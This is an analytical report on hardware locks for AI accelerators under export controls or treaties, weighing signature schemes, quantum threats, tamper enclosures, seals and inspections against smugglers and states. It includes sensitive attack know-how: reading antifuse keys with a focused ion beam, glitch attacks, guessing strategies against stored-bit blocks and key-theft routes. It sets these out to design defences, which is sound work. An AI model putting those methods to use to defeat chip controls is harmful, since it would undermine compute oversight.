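Mathematicians have studied elliptic-curve cryptography in public since 1985, and no published attack that runs on ordinary computers is practical against a well-chosen 256-bit curve. A state with a secret attack would also hesitate to use it on AI chips. If thousands of locked chips suddenly started working, other governments might suspect the algorithm and replace it everywhere, and the state would lose a source of intelligence that could be worth more than the chips. The state could claim to have stolen the key, but other governments might not believe it.

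### Shrinking estimates for a quantum attack

A large enough quantum computer running Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would break elliptic-curve signatures and RSA, the other widely used signature scheme. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) puts current machines at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a machine needs many of them to produce one reliable qubit.

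Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break 2,048-bit RSA have fallen quickly. They went from about a billion physical qubits in 2010 to about a million in 2025, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that fewer than a million could break it in under a week. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) then proposed a design with fewer than 100,000.

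Elliptic curves use shorter keys, so breaking them generally takes a smaller or faster attack. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's estimate for the curve that Bitcoin uses. The French firm Alice & Bob and the American firm IonQ, which build other kinds of quantum computer, have produced still lower estimates. Alice & Bob's appears in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026).

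| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048-bit RSA | Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| | *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Under 100,000 | A month |
| | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Babbush and colleagues | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| | Pappalardo and colleagues | About 30,000 | 1 hour |
| | IonQ | 20,000 | Under 26 days |

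These numbers describe machines that nobody has built, and each rests on different assumptions about the hardware. Pappalardo and colleagues assume qubits that go about 100 years without one common type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If the qubits went only an hour without that error, the RSA attack would need about 45,000 of them. Companies that sell quantum computers have a commercial interest in low estimates. But estimates have fallen across several competing technologies, and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives an even lower one.

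Public estimates may also become a less reliable guide to what the best-informed groups know. Babbush and colleagues argue that researchers should stop publishing the details of better quantum attacks. They withheld their own circuits and published a mathematical proof that the circuits exist and have the stated size. But according to Żarski and colleagues, an independent team published a construction needing comparable resources about three months later, and by late July entrants in an open contest had more than halved the score combining size and effort for the most resource-intensive step.

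Governments have already set dates to stop using elliptic-curve cryptography. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* says that an executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to adopt quantum-resistant signatures by 2031. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* says that NIST plans to disallow the old algorithms after 2035. These dates allow for slow upgrades and don't predict when a quantum computer will be able to break the old algorithms. Still, on the earlier estimate, locked chips would become widespread only between mid-2032 and early 2035, and a lock that relied on elliptic curves alone would be close to obsolete by then.

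### A public key that nobody can replace

NIST (2024) published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. They run on ordinary chips, and their security rests on problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. Two of them, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for signatures. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), while SLH-DSA relies only on a hash function (a newer function of the same type as MD5). A third signature standard, based on the Falcon scheme, was not final at the end of September 2026.

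The new signatures are much longer. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, according to *How ML-DSA-87 Opens the Door to Government Contracts*, a promotional Live Trading News article that reproduces sizes from the standard. A 256-bit elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, its renewal would grow from 640 kilobytes to about 24 megabytes (own arithmetic). A data centre could handle that, but each block would also need a larger circuit and more memory than Petrie allows for.

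Researchers have also had less time to find flaws in newer algorithms. HAWK, a lattice-based candidate, passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation before its designers withdrew it in July 2026 because of a new attack. Żarski and colleagues list two other post-quantum schemes, Rainbow and SIKE, that researchers broke without a quantum computer. A designer who only replaced elliptic curves with the latest algorithm might remove a weakness expected in the 2030s but introduce another that somebody finds next year.

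Unlike a website, Petrie's chips can't switch to a new algorithm if the first was a bad choice, because their public key is fixed in the wiring. This prevents an owner from replacing the key with his own and signing his own licences. However, if someone later calculates or steals the authorisation key, the chips will go on accepting licences signed with it for as long as they run. The authoriser can't tell them to stop, because the message would have to pass through the owner.

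It would be better to wire two public keys into the chip, one for elliptic curves and one for a post-quantum algorithm, and have each block require both signatures. An attacker would then have to break both algorithms. A spare public key doesn't solve the problem, because the chip would still accept the old one. Requiring two signatures makes the block larger, and designers have to decide on it before manufacture.

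### Blocks that don't need the same assumptions

Petrie's answer is the mixture of block designs mentioned earlier. Besides blocks that use other public-key algorithms, he sketches three designs that each remove a different assumption.

The first replaces random numbers with a counter. Each request combines the block's permanent identity number with the number of licences it has used so far, so no two requests are the same. The block keeps count in antifuses, memory cells that a high voltage changes permanently from 0 to 1. At one licence a day for five years, it would need 1,825 antifuses, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000. A chip that used two licences a day, perhaps because its owner often restarted it, would run out in under three years (own arithmetic). The counter protects against a sabotaged random-number generator, but not against a forged signature. It also needs an outside voltage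 source, which Petrie notes an attacker might disable. If the counter stopped, the owner could reuse a licence, so the block should confirm that the count has changed before it starts work.

The second design replaces the public and secret keys with one 256-bit key that both the block and the authoriser hold. The block sends a random number, and the authoriser uses the shared key and the AES-256 cipher to produce the reply. Quantum computers are much less useful here. The best known quantum attack would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, most of which it couldn't run in parallel. (Petrie gives the area of a suitable AES circuit as 20 square micrometres in a 40-nanometre process, which would hold only a few dozen logic gates, so he has probably confused the units.)

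The third design uses no cryptography. A trusted facility fills each block with 10,000 random bits and gives the authoriser a copy. For every licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the authoriser must reply with the bits stored there. The owner passes the reply to the block, so he learns those 50 bits. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, most of them monthly. After that, the owner would know at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret.

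At that point the average request contains 25 bits that the owner doesn't know. Guessing them takes about 34 million (2<sup>25</sup>) tries. The block imposes a one-second delay on each try, so Petrie concludes that it could resist guessing for about a year.

That estimate is too high for the situation he describes, because it uses the average number of unknown bits. If the block picks 50 new positions after every failed try, some requests will include fewer unknown bits than average and be easier to guess. The owner has a three-in-four chance of giving the right bit for each position, since he knows half the bits and guesses half of the rest correctly. His chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)<sup>50</sup>, so he needs (4/3)<sup>50</sup> tries on average. That is about 1.8 million tries, or three weeks at one try a second (own arithmetic).

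Petrie's worst case is also unlikely, because it assumes that no position comes up twice. With random requests, 100 licences would reveal about 3,940 bits. The average number of tries needed then rises to 68 million, which would take 2.2 years. Either way, a successful guess unlocks one block for one month. A larger secret would help far more than a longer delay. With 20,000 bits instead of 10,000, even the worst case would take about 500 years (own arithmetic).

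### Secrets that a laboratory can read

Unlike Petrie's main design, the shared-key block and the block without cryptography both have to store a secret that a laboratory could steal.

Antifuses used to have a reputation for hiding secrets well. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security company IOActive read the antifuse memory of a cheap Raspberry Pi microcontroller. They removed the chip's upper layers and scanned the memory with a focused ion beam, which made cells holding a 1 look brighter than cells holding a 0. After three days working out the layout on two test chips, they could read a target chip with one day of preparation and a few hours on the machine.

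Reading one key would cost a few thousand dollars, since machine time at a university laboratory costs about $200 an hour, or roughly twice that with an operator. The older method of cutting out and imaging each bit would have cost more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key.

The attack reads two neighbouring rows of memory together, so it recovers a key completely only if the other row is blank, which Zonenberg and colleagues think is common in practice. IOActive (2025) considers it highly likely that all products using the same family of memory on the same 40-nanometre process are vulnerable. Nobody has shown the attack on a current AI accelerator, though the team expects the physics to apply to many antifuse memories.

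How much a laboratory gains by reading a key out of a chip depends on how the designer assigns the secrets. If every block of every chip shared one AES key, the covert project could sacrifice one chip to read the key, then make licences for all the blocks. A designer who had switched to symmetric keys to guard against a code-breaking state would then have given a private laboratory a cheap class break.

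If every block has its own secret, reading the memory this way gains the attacker almost nothing. The laboratory has to polish away the chip's wiring to reach the memory, and the keys it finds work only on the chip it has destroyed. The attacker would need a method that leaves the chip working. Such methods may exist, since another entrant in the same Raspberry Pi competition extracted the memory's contents with a fault-injection, or glitch, attack. But the attacker would still have to recover thousands of separate secrets from each chip.

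| Block | What it relies on | Secret on the chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | Elliptic-curve signatures, random numbers | None | Forged signatures |
| Counter | Elliptic-curve signatures, permanent memory | None | Forged signatures, or a counter that the owner can stop |
| Shared key | AES-256, random numbers | 256 bits | Anyone who can read or copy the key |
| No cryptography | Bits that the owner hasn't seen, random numbers | 10,000 bits | Anyone who can read or copy the bits; guessing |

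The trade-off is mildest when the designer adds secret-based blocks to the main signature blocks and lets the chip run only when both kinds permit the work. A private laboratory that read every secret would still have to defeat the signature blocks, and a state that forged signatures would still have to defeat the secret-based ones. If the chip needed only a majority of its blocks unlocked to run, an attacker would have to defeat only the more numerous kind.

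Secret-based blocks can also be defeated by copying, because somebody has to load the secrets and the authoriser has to keep a matching list. A state whose own company made the chips could copy the secrets at the factory, so the blocks are a poor defence against it. A thief could also steal the list, as intruders did in 2011 when they stole data about SecurID login tokens from the security company RSA. Attackers later used that data against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Secret-based blocks are still a good defence against a state that can break codes but had no part in making the chips.

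### Stealing the authorisation key

Stealing the authorisation key gives the same result as breaking the signature, and both adversaries could attempt the theft. The covert project could bribe an employee or hire hackers. The state could use its intelligence services and could steal the key years before openly breaking an agreement.

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker Nvidia and later published some of what it took, including employees' login details and two of the company's code-signing certificates. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals used them to disguise malicious software. Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards, which was a restriction on how people used chips. A British court later found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's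 crimes.

There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained the keys that protect Nvidia's firmware, which a company would normally guard more closely. The theft shows that a small group could steal some signing material from a leading chip company, but not that it could have stolen an authorisation key.

Better-guarded keys have also leaked. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at more than 20 organisations. One victim was the American Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. A federal review board found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

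Petrie recommends keeping authorisation keys in hardware security modules, sealed computers that sign messages without revealing the key. An intruder who takes over the computers around such a module can make it sign licences but can't extract the key. If licence requests contain fresh random numbers, the intruder has to break in again for each renewal. Counter blocks lack this protection, because an owner can predict their future requests and have them signed in advance.

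Petrie also proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key. Suppose a party holding the whole key has a 5% chance of having it stolen over five years. If five parties each held a share with the same 5% risk, and any three could sign, the chance of a thief getting at least three shares would be about 0.12% (own figures, assuming that thefts are independent). That assumption would fail if all five bought the same model of security module and it had a flaw.

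Under a treaty, the adversary may be a state that already holds one share. It then needs only two of the other four, and the chance that thieves obtain them rises roughly 12-fold, to about 1.4% (own arithmetic). Requiring four shares would reduce this risk, but any two holders could then block renewals.

Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a single theft. With 100 keys for a million chips, each key would unlock 10,000, the number at which his security goal starts. A regulator could limit the damage further by mixing the batches before sale. A state with 100,000 chips would then have about 1,000 from each batch, so one stolen key would unlock only 1% of its stock (own example). The authoriser would have to store the keys in different places, or a thief could take all 100 in one burglary. The manufacturer would also need at least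 one new mask for each hardwired public key.

Batch keys offer little protection against quantum computers. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer would take an hour to break one elliptic-curve key, so one machine would break all 100 in just over four days (own arithmetic).

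## Which countermeasures are worth their cost against which adversary?

A countermeasure is worth buying if the harm it prevents or delays, weighted by the chance that someone attacks, exceeds its full cost. With several possible adversaries, the rule is

p<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>H<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub>H<sub>2</sub> + … > C

For each adversary, p is the chance that it attacks while the chips are still useful, r is how much the measure lowers its chance of success, and H is the harm if it succeeds. If the measure only slows the attack, H is the harm avoided during the delay.

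The cost C includes money, chip area, slower computing, development time and lost trust. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a 1–2% cost increase in typical cases, 5% if a regulation required it and 20% if their leaders strongly supported the measure. For 100,000 chips at $68,750 each, those limits are roughly $70–140 million, $340 million and $1.4 billion (own arithmetic).

The longer a control takes to develop, the more chips manufacturers sell without it. If the computing power of installed chips keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, a one-year delay more than doubles the installed computing power that lacks the control.

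A regulator also has to measure r relative to the protection already in place. Suppose two countermeasures each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently. Buying one lowers the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 10%. Buying the second lowers it only from 10% to 1%, a drop of 9 percentage points for what may be the same price.

### Nine measures, four adversaries

In the table below, "high" means the measure blocks or greatly delays a practical way of using chips without permission, "medium" means it makes an attack harder, and "low" means it changes little. Signed firmware, which stops a chip from running low-level software that the manufacturer hasn't signed, is rated on its own. The licence row assumes signed firmware, and all later rows assume signed firmware and licences, with one licence check per chip. Trusted manufacture means the other parties supervise production in a factory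 that the suspected state doesn't control.

A dagger (†) marks a rating based on judgement. The other ratings follow from a documented case, a calculation in an earlier section or the adversary's definition.

| Measure | Smuggler | Covert $1 billion project | Secretly cheating state | Openly defiant state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Low. Smugglers resell chips unaltered. | Medium.† It blocks simple software changes, but a glitch attack may get past it. | Medium.† The state may know of a flaw but risks exposure by using it. | Low.† Thousands of specialists can look for one flaw that opens the whole stock. |
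| Expiring licences | High.† Few buyers will pay for a chip that soon stops. | Medium. The project can afford to remove one check per chip. | Medium.† The authoriser can refuse to renew chips reported as lost. | Medium.† The chips stop unless the state removes the check in time. |
| Tamper-evident seals with inspection | Low. One smuggler passed an inspection and then moved 2,400 chips. | High.† One broken seal can expose the whole project. | Medium.† The state may forge seals or report altered chips as lost. | None. The state turns the inspectors away. |
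| Tamper-responsive enclosures | Low. No known smuggler has tried to open a chip. | High.† Each failed attempt destroys a chip the project paid for. | Medium.† They work between inspections, but the state may have planted a weakness. | Medium.† They work without inspectors, but a state can probably defeat the best current ones. |
| Many on-chip checks | Low.† One check is probably enough to stop a reseller. | High. A little over 200 checks would exceed the project's budget. | High.† Editing ruins most chips, and the state would have to explain the losses. | High.† Few chips survive the editing, unless all the checks share a flaw. |
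| Mixed cryptography | None. Smugglers don't break codes. | Low. The project has no secret code-breaking method. | High.† A forged licence leaves no mark on the chip. | High.† Breaking one algorithm would no longer unlock the stock. |
| Shared key control | Low.† No known smuggler has tried to steal a key. | High.† Bribing one key-holder is no longer enough. | Medium. The state may hold a share itself. | Medium.† The state may have stolen enough shares before its breach. |
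| Destructive sampling | None. Smugglers don't make chips. | Low. The project buys finished chips. | Medium.† Imaging found most changes in older chips, but nobody has published a test on current accelerators. | Medium.† It helps only if inspectors take the samples before the breach. |
| Trusted manufacture | None. Smugglers don't make chips. | Low. The project had no part in making the chips. | High.† The state can't easily plant a flaw. | High.† The state has no planted flaw to use after the breach. |

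Licences provide most of the protection against smugglers, and the countermeasures in the rows below them add little. A regulator worried only about resale could stop there, at least until the licences gave buyers a reason to hire engineers to defeat them.

The ratings in the last two rows are for a state that could influence the chip's design or manufacture. Both measures would rate low against a state that imports all its chips. Trusted manufacture is also the hardest measure politically, because China would have to stop making its own accelerators or let rivals supervise its factories.

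Enclosures and on-chip checks both make physical attacks expensive, so a regulator who already had thousands of checks on each chip would gain little extra protection against the covert project by adding an enclosure. The enclosure would still help against glitch attacks by keeping the attacker's tools away from the chip.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

In the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee design, each accelerator shares a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that checks how the owner uses the accelerator. In the most secure version, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, so it can block work as well as record it. It could also give the owner a signed certificate that the owner trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations, which the owner could show to a regulator without revealing the model.

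A single running total of a cluster's operations can count some of them twice. If one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends its result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends the answer back, the total would include the first 2,000 twice. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every accelerator that contributed, and send the list with the data. With a million contributors, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

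The enclosure has to detect an intrusion before the intruder reaches the processor. One method is to run a fine conducting mesh through the walls and measure its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills it. Another is to send radio waves around the inside and measure changes in the reflections. Designers can add sensors for light, temperature, radiation and voltage. A battery keeps these systems running when the power is off, including during shipping.

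A design without a battery derives a secret key from the tiny manufacturing differences in the mesh. Tampering changes the mesh, so the key is lost. But producing the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the key is used only to decrypt the chip's firmware, one leaked copy of the firmware could make every damaged chip work again.

The right response to an intrusion depends on what the attacker wants. Wiping the secret keys is enough to stop him from signing false statements. To stop him from using the chip, the enclosure has to destroy part of it, for instance by blowing its fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep the sensors and the destructive mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely, which should reassure a buyer who fears a hidden off-switch.

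### Heat, links and repairs

Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, as O'Gara and colleagues note, but Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the enclosure also surrounds the cooling plate, air or liquid has to pass through the wall without leaving a way in for a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but has no straight path for a probe, or a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

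The enclosure must also encrypt data that crosses its wall so that the owner can't read or change it on the way. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, and that encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. Dedicated circuits could reduce both figures.

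Customers may soon pay for most of this encryption anyway. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, announced in 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. A regulator would still need the guarantee processors to control the encryption keys, because that control would reveal which chips the owner had linked together.

Repairs are a bigger problem. Breakdowns during Meta's Llama 3 training run imply at most about 0.15 hardware faults per chip each year. That would be about one a year in an eight-chip server and 11 in a 72-chip rack (own arithmetic). Many of these faults would need only a restart, and others would be in parts outside the enclosure. But if one in ten required someone to open a sealed rack, the owner would have to break the seal about once a year. Manufacturers could include spare chips instead, at extra cost. Small enclosures avoid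 most of these openings but need a custom design for each type of chip. An attacker would also get fewer chips from opening a small enclosure than from opening a rack, which would yield 72.

A false alarm in a tamper-responsive enclosure destroys a working chip. If 0.1% of enclosures had a false alarm each year, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose about $7 million a year. At 1%, the loss would be $69 million a year, which over four years adds up to 4% of the chips' purchase price (our figures, assuming one chip per enclosure). That is nearly all of the 5% that Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept under a regulation.

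### Prototypes in 2026

Sealed computers have existed for decades, mostly to protect banks' cryptographic keys. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American government's standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. In 2001 researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM model by exploiting its software, without opening the case. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a partner listing, describes that company's product, a complete server, as the first cloud-ready server with the top rating, but doesn't mention AI accelerators.

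Work on accelerators is at an earlier stage. According to a job advertisement posted on LessWrong by jonathan h, the company TamperSec develops enclosures to stop tiny physical changes to AI chips and was hiring engineers to design and prototype hardware. A project listed on PL Network reports demonstrating prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at workshops. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented a practical way to destroy a GPU when a sensor detects tampering. None of these groups appears to have published an independent test of a complete enclosure around a working data-centre accelerator.

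Petrie and Aarne thought a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready for use in one to three years, after 2–10 person-years of work. They estimated that the whole system, including the guarantee processor and its software, would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is at most $100 a chip when spread over a million chips. The schedule is a bigger obstacle than the money, because they wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 and the state of the prototypes makes that very unlikely.

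Data-centre owners may pay for some of the development because they want to protect their models from thieves. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks, guarded entrances and accelerators that protect a model even under physical attack. But a regulator needs an enclosure that the owner can't open without consequences, and the threat of theft gives the owner no reason to buy one.

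Regulators could also do without enclosures for some purposes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists enclosures among the proposed solutions but instead proposes checking the traffic between a cluster and the outside world. The paper doesn't cover how to find undeclared chips, and the check can't stop an owner who no longer cares what the records show.

### Seals and surprise visits

Tamper-evident seals are much simpler than enclosures that destroy chips because they need no battery or destructive mechanism. A false alarm leads to an inspector's visit instead of a destroyed chip. If seals for 100,000 chips cost $100 per chip and inspections cost $5 million a year, the total over four years would be $30 million, or about 0.4% of the chips' price (own figures).

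The seals don't have to be very good. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that people have apparently learned to defeat. Suppose an owner has altered 10,000 of his 100,000 chips, and an inspector recognises only one altered seal in five. If the inspector examines 50 chips at random, he has a 64% chance of catching the owner on one visit and a 98% chance over four visits (own arithmetic, assuming each miss is independent of the others). If the owner can make perfect copies of the seals, more visits won't help, so inspectors should use more than one type of seal.

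Ordinary maintenance gives the owner an excuse to break seals. At Meta's hardware fault rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have up to 42 faults a day (own arithmetic). If a technician may open a server after each fault, the owner can disguise tampering with a chip as a repair. Rules could require the owner to keep every removed part for inspection, and cameras could record the repairs. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne proposes tamper-evident security cameras that outside parties can access. Cankaya also treats guards, access control and inspection as essential, and doesn't rely on seals alone.

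Inspectors also have to find the chips, and they will never visit a covert project in an unmarked warehouse, however good the seals on its chips are. Operating licences can solve this problem if the authoriser renews them only for owners who present the chips that inspectors select by serial number. A hidden project would then have to show its chips or do without licences. The rule should limit how many chips an owner may report as lost, because an owner who had altered some would report those.

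None of this works against a state that has expelled the inspectors. At most, earlier inspections would have kept it from opening its chips in bulk before the breach.

Inspections are also slow and labour-intensive. Ansari rates them as ready for use now, but cites an auditing study that found the most demanding kind is not yet feasible. That kind combines short-notice visits with destructive tests and continuous monitoring.

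### When a second algorithm pays for itself

Mixed cryptography has the opposite pattern, because probably only a state could break the signatures. The table applies the decision rule to both measures. It assumes 100,000 chips, a 10% chance that each adversary attacks and $10 billion of harm if the attack succeeds. It also assumes a second signature algorithm would cost $50 million in design work and chip area.

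| Measure | Adversary | Fall in its chance of success | Expected harm avoided | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals with inspection | Covert owner | 60 percentage points | $600 million | $30 million |
| | Openly defiant state | 0.1 points | $1 million | $30 million |
| Mixed cryptography | Covert private project | 0.01 points | $100,000 | $50 million |
| | Code-breaking state | 10 points | $100 million | $50 million |

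(Own figures, chosen to illustrate the rule.)

The estimate for the code-breaking state matters most and is the hardest to defend. Mixed cryptography recovers its cost if it lowers that state's chance of success by 5 percentage points. If the state had only a 2% chance of attacking, the full 10-point reduction would be worth just $20 million, and the regulator should spend the money elsewhere. An intelligence agency may have evidence that a chipmaker lacks about both the chance of an attack and how much mixed cryptography would lower its chance of success.

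The rule is less useful when the possible harm is enormous. If the harm would be $1 trillion, even seals against an openly defiant state would cost $30 million and avoid $100 million of expected harm. A regulator who feared a catastrophe that large would approve almost everything in the first table, so he should then rank the measures by harm avoided per dollar and buy from the top until the budget runs out or the industry will accept no more.

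### How much security is enough?

CNAS recommends hardening chips in stages. Firmware updates would first add a simple operating licence to chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. Manufacturers would then make the chips tamper-evident, and later generations would move towards tamper resistance, so that regulators needed fewer inspections. The estimate Ansari cites, 18 months to four years of development, comes from CNAS's January 2024 report. CNAS also proposed a public prize for finding flaws in existing chips, and export licences that would allow chips into riskier countries as the chips became more secure.

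This plan lets engineers learn from mistakes where failures do less damage. But chips sold in the early stages stay in use. A state could buy chips with weak locks while relations were good and unlock them years later, after the manufacturer had moved on to better designs.

For states, Ansari sets a lower standard, which requires evidence of tampering rather than prevention. He takes it from the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For domestic rules, he would start with the performance counters already on chips, and he would reserve guarantee processors in enclosures for international agreements.

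Evidence is useful only if it arrives in time to act on. The IAEA bases the timing of its inspections partly on how fast a state could turn a material into a weapon, which is about a month for fresh highly enriched uranium and a year for low-enriched uranium. The covert project's 5,900 chips could repeat DeepSeek's V3 run in about ten days, so a quarterly inspection might find the broken seals long after the project had finished its model. By then, governments couldn't be sure of finding every copy of the model, whereas they can seize uranium. Ansari's standard therefore suits slow violations, such as a gradual build-up of unlocked chips, better than a single training run.

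Petrie wants the chip itself to resist physical attack, even by an owner with a laboratory. His on-chip checks need neither inspectors nor a quick political response. But they require a new chip design, and nobody knows whether they would survive a serious attack by a state.

Petrie and Aarne ask only that cheating not be worthwhile for most actors. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for useful but imperfect verification, saying that impromptu inspections made violations less worthwhile. It's a poor example. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it in 1972. British and American teams first visited Soviet sites in 1991. If anything, the case supports the worry that a weak agreement can reassure the side that obeys it.

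### The risk of false confidence

Weak controls can do harm if governments trust them too much. Ansari warns that policies that ignore attackers may create a false sense of security and delay better alternatives. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that without security built into the hardware, attackers have many cheap ways to undermine monitoring. The TEE.fail attack, which used cheap second-hand equipment, gives this some support.

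The danger grows if a government relaxes other rules because it trusts the control. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring of chips could reduce the need for broad export restrictions, but say governments would need extremely high confidence to roll those back. Suppose a government trusts a lock enough to let 100,000 chips into a country it would otherwise have refused, and the lock has a 20% chance of failing on all of them. On average, the country would get 20,000 unlocked chips (own figures), compared with none if there were no lock and the government had refused the exports.

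This is a good argument against replacing export rules with an untested lock, but a weaker one against adding the lock while keeping the rules. Governments can also limit false confidence by certifying each control against a named adversary and budget. A certificate might state that a test team with $10 million and a year had failed to unlock chips in bulk. A minister could then see that nobody had tested the chip against a state. Such certificates would fit well with the export licences CNAS proposes, which already tie a chip's destination to its security features.

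### Decisions that a manufacturer can't postpone

A regulator who faces only smugglers today might reasonably adopt licences now and leave mixed cryptography for later. Waiting would work for some measures. Inspectors can start sealing racks next year, and an authoriser can split its key among several countries after the chips have shipped. Manufacturers might add some enclosures to existing servers, although owners could separate these from the accelerator more easily than they could remove built-in protection.

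Before production, manufacturers must settle the parts of the design that are built into the silicon, including the number of on-chip checks, the algorithms they accept and the fuses that would disable the chip. If manufacturers chose a design in 2027 to withstand the smugglers of 2026, the locked chips might not become widespread until sometime between 2032 and 2035, when the most likely attacker could be a state with a quantum computer.

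In the earlier example, a second signature algorithm costs $50 million for 100,000 chips, while replacing the chips would cost $6.9 billion. The extra algorithm would therefore pay for itself if the chance of needing it exceeded 0.7% (own arithmetic). The case for it is stronger against an openly defiant state, which wouldn't hand its chips back for replacement. CNAS notes that governments need not use such features as soon as manufacturers build them in, so a chip could carry strong protection for years under light rules.

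This reasoning should not be taken as far as putting every possible lock on every chip, because each lock adds circuitry that may contain a flaw, and a dormant off-switch gives foreign buyers a reason to choose Huawei. If the off-switch drove away 1% of the buyers in the example, the manufacturer would lose $69 million in sales, more than the $50 million that the second algorithm costs.
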